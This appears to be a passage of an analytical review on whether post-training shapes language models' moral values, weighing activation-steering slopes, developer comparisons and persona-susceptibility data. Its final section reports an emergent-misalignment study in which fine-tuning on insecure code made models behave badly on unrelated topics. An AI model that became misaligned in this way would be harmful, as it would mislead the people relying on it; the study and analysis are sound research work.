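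None of these experiments compares a persona's effect before and after post-training, so they can't isolate what post-training changed. The closest comparison is *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, which used activation steering instead of personas. It covers seven open base models and their seven instruction-tuned versions, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. The models have between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

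The method starts with about 200 short scenarios for each of the five moral foundations, such as someone mocking a stranger on a train. Another 200 or so describe breaches of ordinary social norms and serve as a comparison. For each foundation and layer, the steering direction is a difference between two averages:

v = average activation for the foundation − average activation for social norms

After scaling v to length 1, the researchers add it to the activations with a strength of α = ρr, where r is the typical length of the activations at that layer and ρ is the size of the push as a fraction of that length. Using a fraction matters because activations in some models are many times longer than in others, so the same absolute push could be tiny in one model and overwhelming in another. The main experiment used values of ρ from −0.20 to +0.20. In the 11 models also tested on general knowledge,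 pushes of this size lowered accuracy by at most 2.25 percentage points.

The models then rated the items of a newer version of the moral foundations questionnaire on a five-point scale. The measure of steerability is the slope:

slope = change in the foundation's score ÷ change in ρ

Scores rose almost linearly with ρ for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. The exceptions were care and authority in the tuned version of Qwen3 30B.

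Post-training made moral values harder to move in some models and easier to move in others. It lowered the slope by a factor of roughly two to four in the Qwen models, but raised it from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral 7B. Two developers can therefore both train for helpfulness and safety but change steerability in opposite directions.

These slopes amount to small changes. At ρ = 0.20, the tuned Llama's score would change by about 0.28 points on the five-point scale and the tuned Mistral's by 0.52. By comparison, a single sentence about Christmas raised purity ratings by 2.45 points in Costa and colleagues' role-play experiment, which used other models and a slightly longer scale. Activation steering also bypasses the step where a model works out what a persona believes, so a tuned model could respond weakly to steering and still play a traditionalist well.

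### Whether tuning weakens the binding foundations

The argument requires tuning to weaken loyalty, authority and purity more than care and fairness, not just to change overall steerability. The appendix of *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* gives the slopes for one model, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B. These slopes are in different units from those above because they are based on the absolute size of the push. The last column is a rough conversion that is not in the paper. It assumes that 1.42 is the average of the five slopes and that activations are about equally long at the layers used.

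| Foundation | Slope, absolute push | Relative to care | Approximate slope, relative push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.239 | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| Fairness | 0.191 | 0.80 | 1.84 |
| Purity | 0.187 | 0.78 | 1.80 |
| Loyalty | 0.081 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Authority | 0.041 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

Of the binding foundations, authority and loyalty respond weakly to steering, as the argument predicts, but purity is almost as steerable as fairness. In an earlier version of the paper, authority also had the smallest slope in the tuned Qwen2.5 7B, at 0.522 compared with 0.864 for care.

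A low slope in a tuned model doesn't mean that tuning lowered it. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had an overall slope of 0.41. If the conversion is about right, the tuned model's slope for authority is close to that average, while its slope for loyalty is nearly twice the average and its slope for purity is more than four times the average. Tuning may therefore have raised the slopes for the other foundations and left authority's about the same, rather than making authority harder to move. Confirming this would require the base model's slope for authority.

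The paper suggests that post-training partly merges authority and loyalty with the model's representation of ordinary social norms. Because the steering direction subtracts social norms, it would then also lose part of the value it is supposed to control. In support of this, the researchers built other directions from the ten internal features that best matched each foundation. These directions shifted authority and loyalty noticeably in the tuned Llama, so the model still represented both values, and the main direction had barely moved them because it captured them poorly.

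Respect for authority resembles respect for convention, so the subtraction might remove some of it even in a model without tuning. But the two were fairly distinct in the base models. The researchers took Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation and calculated how far along each direction their activations lay. They then measured the distance between these positions and those of the social-norm texts, and divided it by the typical spread of the two sets. In the base models, authority had the highest median separation of the five foundations (0.39) and loyalty had the lowest (0.24). This fits the suggestion that tuning did some of the merging, though a value that is easy to detect may not be easy to steer.

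Tuning changed these separations differently in each family. The largest reported change in Llama 3.1 8B was an increase for care (+0.35), as expected if the argument is right. In Mistral 7B, it was an increase for purity (+0.25), which is hard to reconcile with training that suppresses purity. In Qwen2.5 7B, all five foundations became less distinct, by 0.09 to 0.34. Llama 3.1 70B hardly changed.

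A further experiment compares both sides more directly before and after tuning. The researchers pushed each model along a direction running from authority to care and gave it a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values. The push should raise self-transcendence (concern for other people, near and far) and lower conservation (tradition, conformity and security). In the table, positive numbers are changes in the predicted direction per unit of ρ.

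| Model | Rise in self-transcendence: base | Rise in self-transcendence: tuned | Fall in conservation: base | Fall in conservation: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.146 | 0.361 | 0.170 | 0.515 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.046 | 0.188 | 0.043 | 0.103 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.067 | 0.185 | −0.063 | 0.117 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.947 | 0.027 | 1.048 | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.060 | 0.112 | 0.127 | 0.004 |
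| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.617 | −0.022 | 0.315 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3 30B | −0.011 | −0.074 | −0.008 | −0.340 |

If tuning selectively protects liberal values, it should make conservation values harder to move and leave self-transcendence values as movable as before. Only Qwen2.5 14B shows that pattern. Both groups of values became easier to move in Mistral and both Llama models, and harder to move in Qwen2.5 7B and 32B. Qwen3 30B didn't respond as predicted either before or after tuning.

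The two groups aren't fully independent, because the scoring subtracts a model's average answer from each of its answers. A rise in one group therefore tends to appear as a fall in others, so the groups would change together to some extent regardless of tuning. Even so, the table gives the argument little support.

The clearest sign of suppression came from a single question, in which each model placed itself on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. When pushed towards care, the base versions of the three Qwen2.5 models became more liberal, with slopes between −0.59 and −0.68. In their tuned versions, the slope was zero to three decimal places. Llama 3.1 70B also had a slope of zero after tuning, though its base version had become more conservative. The paper suggests that post-training suppresses explicit statements of political identity, but warns that a single question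 is a noisy measure.

Post-training and safety tuning are a plausible explanation, since companies have good reason to stop a chatbot from declaring a party preference. But this explanation concerns what a model says about its own politics, and the same training may not apply when the model follows a persona prompt and speaks as someone else.

### Differences between developers

Costa and colleagues approached the question by comparing developers. They reasoned that developers train on similar public text but post-train their models differently, so properties that vary a lot between developers probably come from post-training, and those that vary little probably come from pre-training.

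Costa and colleagues concluded that post-training mainly determines a model's robustness, the consistency of repeated answers by the same persona, while pre-training mainly determines its susceptibility. Differences between developers accounted for 96% of the variation in robustness across the 15 models (on a logarithmic scale). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 108, while DeepSeek V3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast all scored near 3.3. For susceptibility, differences between developers accounted for 54% of the variation, with a p-value of 0.137.

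The result for susceptibility is weak evidence that the developer doesn't matter. Some of the 54% would arise by chance, because sorting 15 models into six groups explains part of the variation even if the groups mean nothing:

share expected by chance = (6 − 1) ÷ (15 − 1) ≈ 36%

The observed share is well above this, but with so few models it would have to reach about 66% to meet the usual threshold of p = 0.05 in a standard test. Such a test could easily miss a moderately large effect of the developer. The lack of a clear effect is therefore compatible with post-training having either no influence on susceptibility or a considerable one.

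The inference is also weak because all 15 models had been through post-training, a problem that testing more such models wouldn't fix. If every company trains its models to play characters well, that training could make them all similarly susceptible, so post-training could explain why susceptibility differs little between them. Companies also differ in their pre-training data and model designs, so the large differences in robustness may not come entirely from post-training. Comparing base models with their tuned versions avoids both difficulties. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* did this for activation steering and found that tuning made a large difference.

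The safety argument gets some support from purity, the only foundation on which more robust models tended to be less susceptible. If post-training produces robustness, it may also slightly limit how much purity varies. But this is one moderate correlation out of five, and the Claude models are so much more robust than the rest that they could strongly influence it. Any such effect was also too small to make purity vary less than care or fairness in any model.

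### What further training can change

A later experiment by two of the same researchers makes it harder to believe that pre-training fixes susceptibility. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) took four models that had already been through post-training (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B) and trained one copy of each on examples of insecure code and another on matching examples of secure code. Earlier research had shown that training on insecure code can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called *emergent misalignment*. The same happened here. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1's alignment score in open conversation fell from 93.3 to 41.9 on a scale from 0 to 100.

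All versions then answered the moral questionnaire as the same 100 personas that Costa and colleagues used. Training on insecure code raised susceptibility by 70% on average, with increases of 37% to 112% across the four families. This average increase is larger than the gap of about 60% between the least and most susceptible of the 15 models in the earlier comparison, even though the additional training was short and its data never mentioned morality.

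Robustness fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code. This fits the view that robustness depends on the later stages of training, and suggests that almost any further training can weaken it.

The rise in susceptibility appears to support the safety argument. Damaging a model's alignment made its moral ratings vary more from one persona to another, as if safety tuning had been keeping them stable. When Costa and Vicente trained two Qwen models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports, susceptibility rose by only 4% to 16%, and it rose more where alignment had fallen more. Good medical advice lowered it slightly.

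The ratings suggest that the extra training made GPT-4o's answers more extreme rather than releasing suppressed values. GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of its answers before the training and in 73% afterwards, compared with 48% after training on secure code. If one persona's rating goes from 2 to 0 and another's from 4 to 5, the gap between them grows from 2 points to 5, although neither persona has become more convincing. The ratings have also become cruder, so a persona that values purity a little and one that values it deeply might now both give it a 5.

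Measurements inside Qwen3-235B agree with this. Costa and Vicente recorded the model's activations for 1,000 persona prompts and calculated how many directions the variation between them effectively occupied:

effective directions = (Σλ)² ÷ Σλ²

Each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. The result is 10 if ten directions share the variation equally and 1 if one direction contains all of it. After training on insecure code, the result was lower than in either the original model or the copy trained on secure code, most clearly in the last layers. The personas had become less distinct from one another inside the model, even though their ratings were further apart.

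The increase also extended beyond morality. Costa and Vicente repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with a standard personality test, whose 44 items cover traits such as being talkative. Susceptibility rose by 88% after training on insecure code and by 1% after training on secure code. Developers have little reason to use safety tuning to stop a persona from being talkative, so the removal of a safeguard on particular values doesn't easily explain the large increase.
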